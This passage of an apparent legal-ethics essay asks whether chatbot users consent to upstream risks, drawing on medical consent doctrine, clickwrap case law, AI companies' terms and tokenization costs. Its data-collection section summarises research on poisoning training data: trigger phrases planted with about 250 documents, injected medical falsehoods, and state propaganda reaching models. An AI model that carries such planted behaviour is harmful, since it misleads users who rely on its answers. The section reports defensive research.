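Better forms would not close the gap entirely, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill explains in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003). People consent to an act under a description, and they need not consent to it under another, even if both descriptions are true. Canterbury agreed to an operation on his back, but it doesn't follow that he agreed to an operation that paralyses one patient in a hundred, although it was the same operation. Any description leaves something out, so complete and wholly specific consent is impossible.

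O'Neill argues that consent still has a purpose, which is to assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. Consent can do this if people control how much information they receive and can later withdraw. Her argument defends a deployer against the complaint that it failed to list every upstream choice. It also supports the scope test, under which the developer must justify by other means whatever the description leaves out, for instance by showing that it built the model with care.

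### Doctors, sellers and drug makers

Stein's *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding principles of informed consent to the defence of assumption of risk. Whether those principles fit depends on how closely a chatbot user resembles a patient.

In medicine, failing to warn a patient of a risk is a separate wrong from operating without her permission, which is battery. Canterbury sued too late to claim for battery, but his case about the missing warning went ahead as negligence. The UK Supreme Court describes the duty to warn as a duty not to expose a person to a risk that she would otherwise have avoided. That description could cover advice as well as surgery, so there may have been a risk for the woman in Addis Ababa to consent to, even though the chatbot did nothing to her body and she took the medicines herself.

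A doctor's loyalty to the patient is a harder obstacle. According to *Canterbury*, a patient's trust creates obligations beyond those of an arm's-length deal, and the doctor must name reasonable alternatives even if they mean less work for her. A seller may not lie about its product but generally need not recommend a competitor's. Ordinary sales rules do not require a deployer to mention that a pharmacist, or another company's model, would answer better in Amharic. But the court also relied on the patient's having nobody but the doctor to ask, and it measured the doctor's duty by the same standard of reasonable care that the law applies to others. Users depend on developers in a similar way for facts about training data, since hardly anyone outside the company has them. This dependence supports a duty to disclose known dangers, but it is a much weaker basis for a duty to recommend alternatives.

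A doctor asks for consent to a particular treatment after learning something about the patient, whereas a deployer usually asks once, when someone opens an account. At that point nobody knows whether she will want film reviews or medical advice, so the deployer cannot consider what matters to her in particular.

A review board also protects research subjects. Before anyone approaches them, the board must approve the consent form and find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Subjects therefore choose only among approved studies, while a general-purpose chatbot normally reaches the public without comparable approval. Everyday medicine differs less from chatbots in this respect because no committee reviews each operation, although surgeons need a licence and drugs need a regulator's approval.

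Drug makers seldom speak to patients about risk, which at first makes them seem a better comparison for developers, but they usually rely on a doctor's judgement. Under the American *learned intermediary* rule, the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient's history and can decide whether the drug suits her. Where no doctor makes that judgement, as in some mass vaccination programmes, courts have required a warning to the patients themselves. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey's highest court also declined to let a company rely on the rule automatically after it had advertised a contraceptive directly to women.

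Most chatbot users have no such expert between them and the developer. The deployer may have received the developer's technical documents, but it has not examined the user and is selling her something. If a developer tells only the deployer that its model is unreliable on drug interactions, the warning does not reach the user, the one person who could act on it. A hospital that gives a model to its doctors is different, because a doctor can check the answer before it affects a patient.

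### Patients whose doctors use AI

Whether doctors must tell patients that they used a machine-learning tool has been in dispute for several years. Cohen (2020) raised the question in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* with the example of a doctor who recommends HIV-prevention medicine partly because such a tool has flagged the patient as at risk. There are still few American cases on the point. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that current consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, though there are exceptions.

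European law requires more, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and a 2025 Italian law requires it whenever AI is used in her care.

The case for telling patients about the use of AI begins with materiality. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) presents an article by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who cite surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified. These figures suggest that many reasonable patients would consider the use of AI significant, though patients who are uncomfortable with it might not decide differently. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health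 Clinicians* takes the strongest position, that clinicians must always disclose their use of AI and let the client opt out.

Mello and her colleagues think that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. Patients differ on what they want to know. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools are his own business, while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A specialist in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons should also need permission for their choice of sutures. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* bases disclosure on the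 tool's role, so that a hospital need not tell each patient about routine grammar correction but should disclose an interactive chatbot or a personal risk estimate.

In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejects a general duty to disclose. He thinks advocates exaggerate some of the risks, and that it is inconsistent to demand warnings about biased software when doctors give none about their own biases. He argues that if a tool is unreliable in new settings, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it rather than ask patients to accept the danger. He fears hospitals and developers will use disclosure to avoid accountability.

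Much of this argument depends on the tool being one that supports a clinician's decision and does not change after approval. A public chatbot has no clinician to catch its errors, and its deployer can alter it at any time, so his reasons for saying nothing are weaker there. His fear about accountability still applies. If a developer knew that its data contained false drug advice and could easily have removed it, a notice that training data may contain errors would be a poor excuse for leaving it in.

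Consent in medicine also often falls short of medicine's own standard. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes the "front-door consent" that clinics collect before discussing treatment. The forms are long, patients rarely read or understand them, and the clinic won't treat anyone who refuses to sign. These forms are more like the terms of a software licence than the conversation that *Montgomery* requires.

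## What users agree to in software licences and chatbot terms

After a patient signs a form on arriving at a clinic, a doctor must still explain the treatment, but nobody explains a software company's terms of use to its users. A judge deciding whether those terms bind a user checks whether she had fair notice that they existed and whether she did something that counts as agreeing to them. The judge will not usually ask what she understood.

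### How a licence binds someone who has not read it

Under contract law, agreement depends on how a person's conduct would look to a reasonable observer, so someone who signs a contract without reading it is usually still bound. Software made this harder to apply because customers often paid before they could see the terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version of a telephone directory database on CD-ROM and resold the listings on the internet, although the licence ruled out commercial use. The box mentioned the licence but did not print its terms. The program showed them on the screen and would not run until he accepted. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence because he could have read it and returned the software for a refund.

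The court compared the licence to the leaflet in a medicine box, which lists drug interactions but which the buyer cannot read until she has paid. The comparison suits Zeidenberg's case, since he would have found the rule he broke if he had read his screen. It suits chatbots less well, because their terms mainly inform users that the company does not promise correct answers, whereas a patient can learn from the leaflet which medicines not to combine.

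Notice has to be visible, however. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had clicked a "Download" button to get a free program, and later alleged that it reported their downloads to Netscape. The company relied on a clause requiring arbitration, a private hearing instead of a court case. The page mentioned the licence terms only below the button, where users had to scroll down to see the notice. The federal appeals court in New York refused to enforce the clause, because a reasonably prudent person would not have known that the terms existed.

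Companies now mostly use either *clickwrap*, where the user accepts the terms by clicking a button or ticking a box, or a *sign-in notice*, where a line near the button states that continuing counts as agreement. Small details can decide whether such a notice is binding. In *Keebaugh v. Warner Bros.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a notice under the "Play" button bound players of a mobile game. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a divided panel of the same court held that a customer of a fitness service was not bound by its terms. One of the notices on the pages she went through stated that "signing up" meant agreeing, but the button beside it was labelled "Continue".

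In February 2026, a trial court in California followed *Keebaugh* and sent a lawsuit against the games company Roblox to arbitration. Two parents had sued, alleging that Roblox secretly recorded their daughter's online activity. Roblox replied that the family had clicked buttons such as "Sign Up" and "Buy" many times over almost two years, each time beside a notice about the terms (Top Class Actions, 2026). Vedder's *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors* recommends the case to companies as a guide.

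Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, has asked new users to agree to its terms in two ways. In 2023 they had to tick a box under a link to the terms. By August 2024 the company showed only a notice beside the "Join" or "Continue" button. It described both screens in a court motion and argued that judges routinely enforce either kind of agreement. The motion is attached to *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), in which a Texas mother told a US Senate committee that the chatbot had encouraged her teenage son to harm himself. She objected to her son being held to a contract he had supposedly made at 15. Character.AI answered that a minor's contract is valid until someone cancels it, and that an arbitrator should decide whether anyone had.

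All these disputes except *ProCD* were about where a claim should be heard. A judge who sends a claim to arbitration has not found that the user accepted the risk of the harm, and the arbitrator may still hold the company liable. Of the five tests, the cases bear mostly on authorisation, but the courts required less than that test does, because a click can bind a user who had no idea what she was agreeing to.

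### Limits on what a click can do

American judges can refuse to enforce a term that is *unconscionable*. The D.C. Circuit gave the usual definition in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), which requires that one party lacked a meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favour the other. A shop had sold Mrs Williams furniture on credit under a clause that kept every earlier purchase as security until she had paid for everything. When she fell behind, it tried to repossess all of it. Chatbot terms are less obviously unconscionable because many users pay nothing and can go to a competitor, although that gives them little choice if the competitor has the same clauses.

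European law gives consumers more protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a seller's liability for a customer's death or injury or bind consumers to conditions they had no real opportunity to learn of beforehand. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses much the same test and also forbids businesses outright to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

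In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues applied the European test to the terms of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two annotators separately read each service's terms using a list of 59 questions, and a colleague experienced with legal terms settled their disagreements. Pandit and colleagues concluded that the terms are probably not in good faith and are potentially unfair to consumers. Courts do not have to agree. The directive exempts a plainly worded definition of what the company is selling, so a company could argue that all it sells is text that may be wrong. But the researchers found that none of the six clearly described what its service does, which makes the exemption harder to claim.

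How much protection users get depends on where they live. OpenAI has a separate contract, the *Europe Terms of Use*, for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A ChatGPT user in Addis Ababa gets OpenAI's general terms, under Californian law. In its French terms of May 2024, Google (2024) acknowledged a legal guarantee that digital services conform to the contract, whereas its American terms offer services "as is". It is uncertain whether one false answer would breach such a guarantee, since a company could reply that occasional errors are normal for a chatbot.

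### What the terms contain

Most users outside Europe accept the general terms of the three companies: OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and Google's American terms for its services (2026). The details of Character.AI's August 2025 terms come from an automated review by Terms.Law (2026), which quotes some of the clauses, and from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. A.F. also gave the Senate the $100 figure in the table. To *indemnify* a company is to promise to cover its losses, typically when somebody else sues it.

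| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "As is" clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning about accuracy | Output may be wrong. The user must evaluate it and not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. | Output may be wrong even if its detail makes it look accurate. The user should confirm it independently. | No promise of accuracy. The user should not rely on the service for medical, legal or financial advice. | Chats are unpredictable and may be inaccurate or offensive. |
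| Most the company will pay | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater |
| Who indemnifies whom | Business users indemnify OpenAI | Every user indemnifies Anthropic | Business users indemnify Google | Every user indemnifies Character.AI |
| Right to change | May change the service. Gives 30 days' notice of new terms that materially harm the user. | May change or end the service at any time without notice | Gives reasonable notice of changes that materially harm use, except in urgent cases | New terms apply 30 days after notice. May end a user's access without notice. |
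| Stages mentioned | Data collection (users' own chats only), deployment | Data collection (users' own chats only), deployment | Deployment, and a general licence to develop technology with users' content | Deployment, and a broad licence to users' content |

The caps are low compared with the harm a wrong answer about medicines can do. A user who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. A free user who was hospitalised could recover at most $100 or $200, if a court enforced the cap in an injury suit. Google does not apply its limits to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Anthropic extends its limits to negligence, as far as the law permits, and to foreseeable harm. American research rules forbid such limits in consent forms.

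Anthropic's warning about accuracy is the best of the four. Anthropic explains that detail can make a false answer look true, which helps readers understand how a chatbot misleads people in a way that a bare notice of errors does not. Google's advice not to rely on its services for medical purposes is also useful because it names a kind of use, not just the possibility of error. A woman who had read either warning before asking about her two medicines would have had a reason to check the answer.

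A user who read the contracts would still have learned almost nothing about how the model was made. OpenAI attributes errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", which is the closest any of the three American contracts comes to describing pretraining. None of the three mentions how the company filters its training text, what its raters reward, or how its tokenizer treats different languages. Where they discuss training, it is only to let the company use the customer's material for future models. Anthropic and Google reserve the right to raise or lower limits on their services. These might include a limit on how much of a conversation the model can take into account, but no reader could infer that an Amharic conversation reaches that limit sooner than an English one.

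A careful user may also not be free to investigate. OpenAI's terms forbid her to extract output automatically, so she could not use a script to put a thousand test questions about medicines to ChatGPT. She could type them one at a time, or sign up for the programming interface under the business terms. Google bans adversarial prompting outside its own testing programmes. Pandit and colleagues conclude that users have responsibilities they cannot fulfil without breaking the terms. That is too strong for checking a single answer, which a user can do by asking a pharmacist, but it is fair for investigating what caused the answer.

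They also found that all six services reserved the right to change without notice. Google's American terms of July 2026 are somewhat better, because they provide for notice of changes that materially harm someone's use. But a deployer that removes an instruction to send people with questions about medicines to a pharmacist may well not think this materially harms anyone's use, and so would not announce it.

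### What business customers get

Firms that build on a model sign a different contract. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, cover its programming interface and ChatGPT Enterprise. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each promised to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over what their models produced. All three also covered claims about their training data, and so agreed to bear one risk from an upstream choice, the collection of that data.

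OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make no such promise in their consumer terms to an individual who is sued for publishing a chatbot's text. Under Anthropic's terms, she might have to pay the company's legal costs. One explanation is that business customers can negotiate, and their lawyers ask about copyright before they sign. Copyright claims are also easier to insure against than mistakes, since they come from a limited number of rights holders, while a chatbot can be wrong about anything.

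The business indemnities are also limited. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's does not apply to a feature that generates voices. More importantly, the indemnities protect customers from other people's copyright claims but do not pay for the consequences of a false answer. OpenAI's *Service Terms* require hospitals and other customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify what it tells them and exercise independent professional judgement. This is reasonable for doctors, who are trained to do it, but the consumer terms place a similar duty to evaluate answers on people who may be asking because they do not know the answer.

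### Who reads the terms

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) tested how closely 543 American university students read the terms of service and privacy policy of NameDrop, a fictitious social network they were asked to join. At a normal reading speed, the terms would have taken at least 15 minutes and the policy about half an hour. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms. 74% used a quick sign-up option that skipped the policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Under the terms, NameDrop would share users' data with employers and the National Security Agency, and users would give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses.

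Students joining a new website for a study had little to lose, and might have read a loan agreement more carefully. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, avoids that problem by using records of ordinary browsing. It covers 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence, and most of them left before they could have read much of it. The records could have missed people who read a licence later, during installation, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be no more than 2%.

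Pandit and colleagues cite a newer study by Tao and colleagues, which found that the privacy policies of 11 AI providers became longer and vaguer over time.

Software that reads terms for people is not yet a dependable substitute for reading them, though it might make the older figures matter less. Terms.Law's comparison of companies lists arbitration as the way to settle disputes with Anthropic, but Anthropic sends them to the courts of San Francisco. ConductAtlas withdrew 13 clauses it had attributed to Character.AI's terms because the quoted text appeared in none of its saved copies.

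### The case for terms that nobody reads

The court in *ProCD* defended the licence partly because it stopped businesses from buying the cheap version, which let ProCD keep the price low for consumers. Limits on liability can have a similar effect. A company that had to pay for every harmful answer would have to charge more or refuse risky questions. Either could hurt people who can't afford a doctor and for whom an imperfect chatbot is better than nothing. Anthropic tells users that it would not offer its services on these terms without the limits, which is quite believable given how many people use them for free.

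Leaving a loss with the user saves society money only if she can prevent it or absorb it more cheaply than the company can. She can often prevent harm from a doubtful answer by checking it, but she cannot remove a false health blog from the training data, which the developer could do once for everybody. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that when buyers cannot see quality, sellers of better goods may be unable to charge more for them and may stop offering them. A developer that spends heavily on filtering its training data has the same difficulty if customers cannot detect the result. A low price may then partly reflect skipped precautions, and users cannot tell whether they would have preferred to pay for them.

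Like Hansson's reciprocity argument, the defence from low prices is about whether the bargain is fair, not about what users agreed to.

Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde offered a different defence in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). If enough customers compare terms, and sellers cannot tell them from the rest, sellers have to offer everyone decent terms to keep their business. Customers who don't compare terms then benefit from those who do. Bakos and his colleagues doubted that one or two readers in a thousand were enough. Journalists and researchers can help, though, since one of them can warn thousands of people about a bad clause. The differences in the table, such as Google's higher cap and OpenAI's decision not to demand indemnities from individuals, suggest that companies face some pressure over their terms and do not all take the same view.

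The evidence from AI companies is mostly discouraging. All six services that Pandit and colleagues examined disclaimed any assurance of accuracy or performance, for both paying and non-paying users. An earlier study they cite, by Edwards and colleagues, found that 13 providers unconditionally assigned users the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content. Careful readers can put pressure on a company only over what they can read, and comparing every chatbot's terms would not tell them which developer had filtered its health data best. Independent tests of the models' answers would put more pressure on developers to filter that data well, and people could use the results without reading a contract.

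The remaining defence relies on what adult users should already know, such as that a chatbot is not a doctor. This defence has some force even against upstream choices, because the same precaution can work whatever the cause. The woman in Addis Ababa could have avoided the harm in all five histories by asking a pharmacist before taking the medicines, even if she had never heard of tokenizers or training data. A company may reasonably question why it should have to explain causes when an instruction to check would have protected her.

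The strength of that answer depends on how she received the instruction. An instruction on the screen beside the chatbot's answer about medicines would give her a real opportunity to protect herself, but the same words give her much less of one in terms she accepted months earlier, which the company has every reason to believe she did not read. She also had reason to be confident in the chatbot, because she had told it about her allergy that same day. She could know that a chatbot is not a doctor and still not know that it had lost that message.

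## Risks from data collection

A false sentence about two medicines can get from a health blog into a chatbot's answer without anyone at the developer reading it. A program copies the page while crawling the web, and filters then determine whether it is kept. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested an open set of such filters, which check a page's length, language, repetitiveness and apparent writing quality. A fluent page containing a false claim can pass all of these checks. Pretraining then makes the model more likely to reproduce the page's wording. If few other pages mention the same two medicines, little in the training data counteracts this, and the model may repeat the claim when a user asks about them months later.

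The blogger may have made an honest mistake. But nearly anyone can publish on the web, so someone can also put text there to change how future models answer. Researchers call this *data poisoning*. It is harder to say that users accept this risk than the risk of honest error, because another person may have intended the user's loss.

### Planted text

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 harmful documents in the training data were enough for an attack to work on models of every size tested. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the study, the largest test of that assumption so far, in October 2025. The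 team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents, of which 100 proved too few. The largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

The models produced gibberish only when their input contained a particular phrase. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues made an existing model switch from English to German in the same way, though more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They did not plant false facts or test whether either effect would survive the fine-tuning that commercial models go through. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and the biggest models now have many times more than 13 billion weights. The study weakens the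 argument that a few bad pages can do no harm because trillions of good tokens will outweigh them, but it is not evidence that a handful of blog posts could cause a wrong answer about medicines.

An earlier study is closer to the case of the woman in Addis Ababa, because it used false medical text. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital group where he works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the damage. A developer could therefore run the usual tests and sincerely believe its model was sound.

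Oermann's team also built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A deployer could use such a program without finding the pages responsible, because it works on the answers.

Both studies put the harmful text directly into the training data. On the real web, the text would first have to get through crawling and filtering. In 2026, Graf and colleagues simulated this process without planting anything on live sites. They estimated that text added by outsiders to other people's pages could get through on about 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training set.

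They also trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to favour the promoted company, but fine-tuning on clean examples removed much of this bias. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the larger ones, which had up to 1.3 billion weights. This is fairly good news for users, though fine-tuning may not work the same way on a false claim the model has learned about a drug.

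### Propaganda

Governments already publish text in bulk, and some of it may be meant for chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false stories from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Meduza (2025) noted that a month earlier the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, had judged that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI, a practice now called *LLM grooming*.

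*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, disputes both the size of the problem and its cause. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and classified the 416 answers by hand. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one treated the claim as unverified or disputed. Nearly all the citations were in answers to very specific questions about matters that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such a gap a *data void*. A chatbot that searches the web on such a subject finds the propaganda because hardly anyone else has written about it. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, and for counting answers that flagged a story as false together with answers that endorsed it.

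The study's sample was small, entirely in English and collected on one day, so the true rate remains uncertain. Its results do make deliberate manipulation look less important than NewsGuard had suggested. That is little comfort to someone whose question falls into a data void, as a question in Amharic about two uncommon medicines might.

The audit also depended heavily on what chatbots found by searching, which reveals little about their training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied training more directly in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), which examined ordinary state media rather than planted fakes. In an open training set, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then further trained Llama 2, an open model, on such news. After as few as 6,400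 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models fit the same pattern. In blind comparisons, human raters found the Chinese answer to a question about China's leaders or institutions more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

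Waight and colleagues concede on the website Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the point alone, because companies keep their training data secret. Together, the studies make a persuasive case, and co-author Solomon Messing got similar results when he repeated the core studies on newer models. Another co-author, Brandon Stewart, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that governments sometimes influence models unintentionally. For example, a ministry may script the news for its own citizens without considering the effect on chatbots.

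### Whose text it is

The mix of training text also depends on which publishers withhold theirs. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched large web training collections for pages from state and public media. Among the English pages they found, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but the rise is nearly as steep under the 2022 classification. The last jump came after publishers began opting out of web crawlers. It occurred because pages from independent broadcasters became several times rarer, while the frequency of pages from controlled outlets changed far less.

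The same rule for collecting text exposes Amharic speakers to a slant that English speakers may hardly notice. State and public media together supplied 6.5% of Amharic pages in 2025, compared with only 0.19% of English pages, and controlled outlets supplied 43.7% of that 6.5%. The slant is more likely to distort an answer about politics than one about antibiotics.

Unlike the broadcasters, most people whose words end up in a training set never had the chance to refuse. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, point out that scraping gives people no notice, and that even those who agree cannot foresee the results. A voice actor who records audiobooks may have agreed to nothing else, yet the finished system could be used to make that voice endorse a politician.

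A writer's consent to the use of their work is separate from a user's acceptance of the model's risks. The health blogger's permission to train on the blog would not have made its claims true. If careful publishers refuse permission and careless ones do not, a developer that respects everybody's wishes may end up with a worse model, and users will bear that risk too.

### Chats as training text

Users supply training text when they talk to a chatbot. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, examined 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was a notice in its chatbot, because its privacy policy did not mention AI training. Anthropic had previously asked for permission,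 but in September 2025 it switched to using consumers' chats unless they opt out. Business customers' data, by contrast, typically stayed out of training unless they chose otherwise.

Four of the six companies appeared to train on chats from children, though Google did so only for teenagers who opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some chats indefinitely. Google and OpenAI warned that human reviewers might read users' chats. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

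Data collection mostly endangers privacy. Models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training text, and hackers may steal stored conversations. The woman mentioned her swollen face to get a safe answer. If her deployer followed the usual default, that message could become training text for a later model, even though it had dropped out of the conversation where she needed it.

An opt-out would prevent some of this. It keeps a user's chats out of future training, and at Anthropic it cuts the normal storage period from five years to thirty days. It does not make the current model's answers safer or undo training that has already happened. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that removing one person's influence from a finished model is very hard without retraining the whole model, which a developer will rarely do for a single customer. King and colleagues found that Amazon's and Meta's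 policies specified no clear way to opt out.

### Whether users accept these risks

Users can most easily accept the risks of data collection when the data is their own chats. The company knows what it intends to do with the chats and can explain it in two sentences. Suppose it shows a user a plain notice, which includes the risk to her privacy, beside a working switch that turns collection off. If she reads the notice and leaves collection on, she has consented much as Simmons's board members do by staying silent.

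Under the defaults that King and colleagues describe, users usually cannot be said to have accepted the risks of data collection. King and colleagues had to consult six documents to learn what OpenAI did with chats. Most people never change a default, especially one they cannot see, so leaving it unchanged is poor evidence that they agree to it. OpenAI labelled its switch for training on chats "Improve the model for everyone", which describes the benefit but not the risk. Even a user who understood the switch would have agreed only to help train a model, not to the risk that the model might reveal her medical history to a stranger.

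It is harder to say that users accept the risk from false and planted text. A deployer can argue that everybody knows the internet is full of falsehoods, so a program built from it needs no warning, and that may be enough for trivial questions. But a website's reader can check who wrote the page and what else the site is selling, while a chatbot's answer may arrive without those clues. A user who knows that people lie online still cannot tell how often their lies reach an answer, and even the standard medical benchmarks failed to show this in Oermann's study. The consumer contracts do not help her. Anthropic explains on its research pages that anyone can write something that ends up in training data, but a person with a question about antibiotics is unlikely to look there first.

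The user is normally free to refuse, provided she can reach and afford a pharmacist. She has not authorised anything, unless using a chatbot counts as agreeing to tolerate sabotage. Deliberate planting makes the most difference to the scope test. By Feinberg's reasoning about Baldwin and the undercover agent, a user who accepts honest mistakes has not also accepted a stranger's lie. The comparison is imperfect because the state itself deceived Baldwin, whereas a developer is one of the poisoner's victims. That difference may be a reason not to make the developer pay, but it does not show that the user agreed.

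### Risks that nobody has identified

Developers have not read their training data either. Graf and colleagues describe the datasets as "beyond what humans can scrutinize". For example, the English collection that Li and colleagues searched contains over 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 80,000 years to finish it.

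A developer can learn much about a dataset without reading it. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles by matching web addresses, and Waight and colleagues found state news by matching short sequences of words. A developer could use these methods to find health sites with a record of false advice. Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, and the summaries that California now requires are too general to help. No developer can know every sentence in its data, but a developer that doesn't know which health sites it used probably hasn't checked.

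People can accept a risk that nobody has identified if they know where knowledge is lacking, like Feinberg's patient or a research subject who is told that a treatment may carry unforeseeable risks. A user could likewise accept the errors that remain after a careful search if the deployer told her that the training text came from the open web and that people had read almost none of it, and also told her whether anyone had tested the model's answers about medicines in her language.

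A user who accepts unforeseeable risks does not thereby accept errors that were missed only because nobody looked for them. A patient in a trial relies on researchers to have studied what they reasonably could, and telling her that some risks are unforeseeable would mislead her if they had skipped the obvious tests. Whether the false blog about the two medicines was this kind of error depends on what the developer checked before training, which hardly anyone outside the company can currently find out.

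## Risks from tokenization

Outsiders can study a tokenizer much more easily than a training set. OpenAI, Meta and several other developers publish their vocabularies, so anyone can tokenize a sentence and count the tokens. Researchers have measured tokenization's effect on different languages quite precisely, and a developer could state most of that effect in one number per language.

### How a developer makes a vocabulary

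Most popular tokenizers use *byte-pair encoding* or a variant of it. A program starts with single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and then repeats the process. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) gives the example of "she shakes shoes", which starts as 16 characters, including the two spaces. "S" and "h" occur together three times, so the program first merges them into "sh". It next joins a space to "sh", and then "e" to "s", which leaves nine tokens. A developer runs the same procedure on a very large sample and stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which was about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o.

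English dominates most samples, so most merges produce English words and parts of words, and few produce text in scripts that are rare in the sample.

The developer must choose the vocabulary before pretraining because the model learns a separate set of numbers for each token. Churchill and Skiena tried adding tokens to a small finished model without retraining it. The model often processed the shortened sentences much as it had the originals, but they still think the best remedy is to choose the vocabulary carefully at the start. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but the tokenizer stays the same for every request until the developer releases a model with a different one.

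### Measuring the premium

The *token premium* compares the same sentences in two languages:

token premium = total tokens in the language ÷ total tokens in English

Suppose a language has a premium of 2. At the same price per token, a business that pays $10 to process a text in English pays $20 to process its translation. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds as much text as a 64,000-token window holds in English. Answers also take about twice as long to appear, because the model generates one token at a time.

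The main measurements of 2026 use FLORES-200, a collection of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. Since the meaning stays the same, differences in token counts come from the language, its script and the tokenizer. Somide measured 19 African languages this way and found a median premium of 1.88 on GPT-5's tokenizer. The premiums ranged from 1.35 for Hausa to 8.92 for text in N'Ko, an alphabet for the Manding languages of West Africa.

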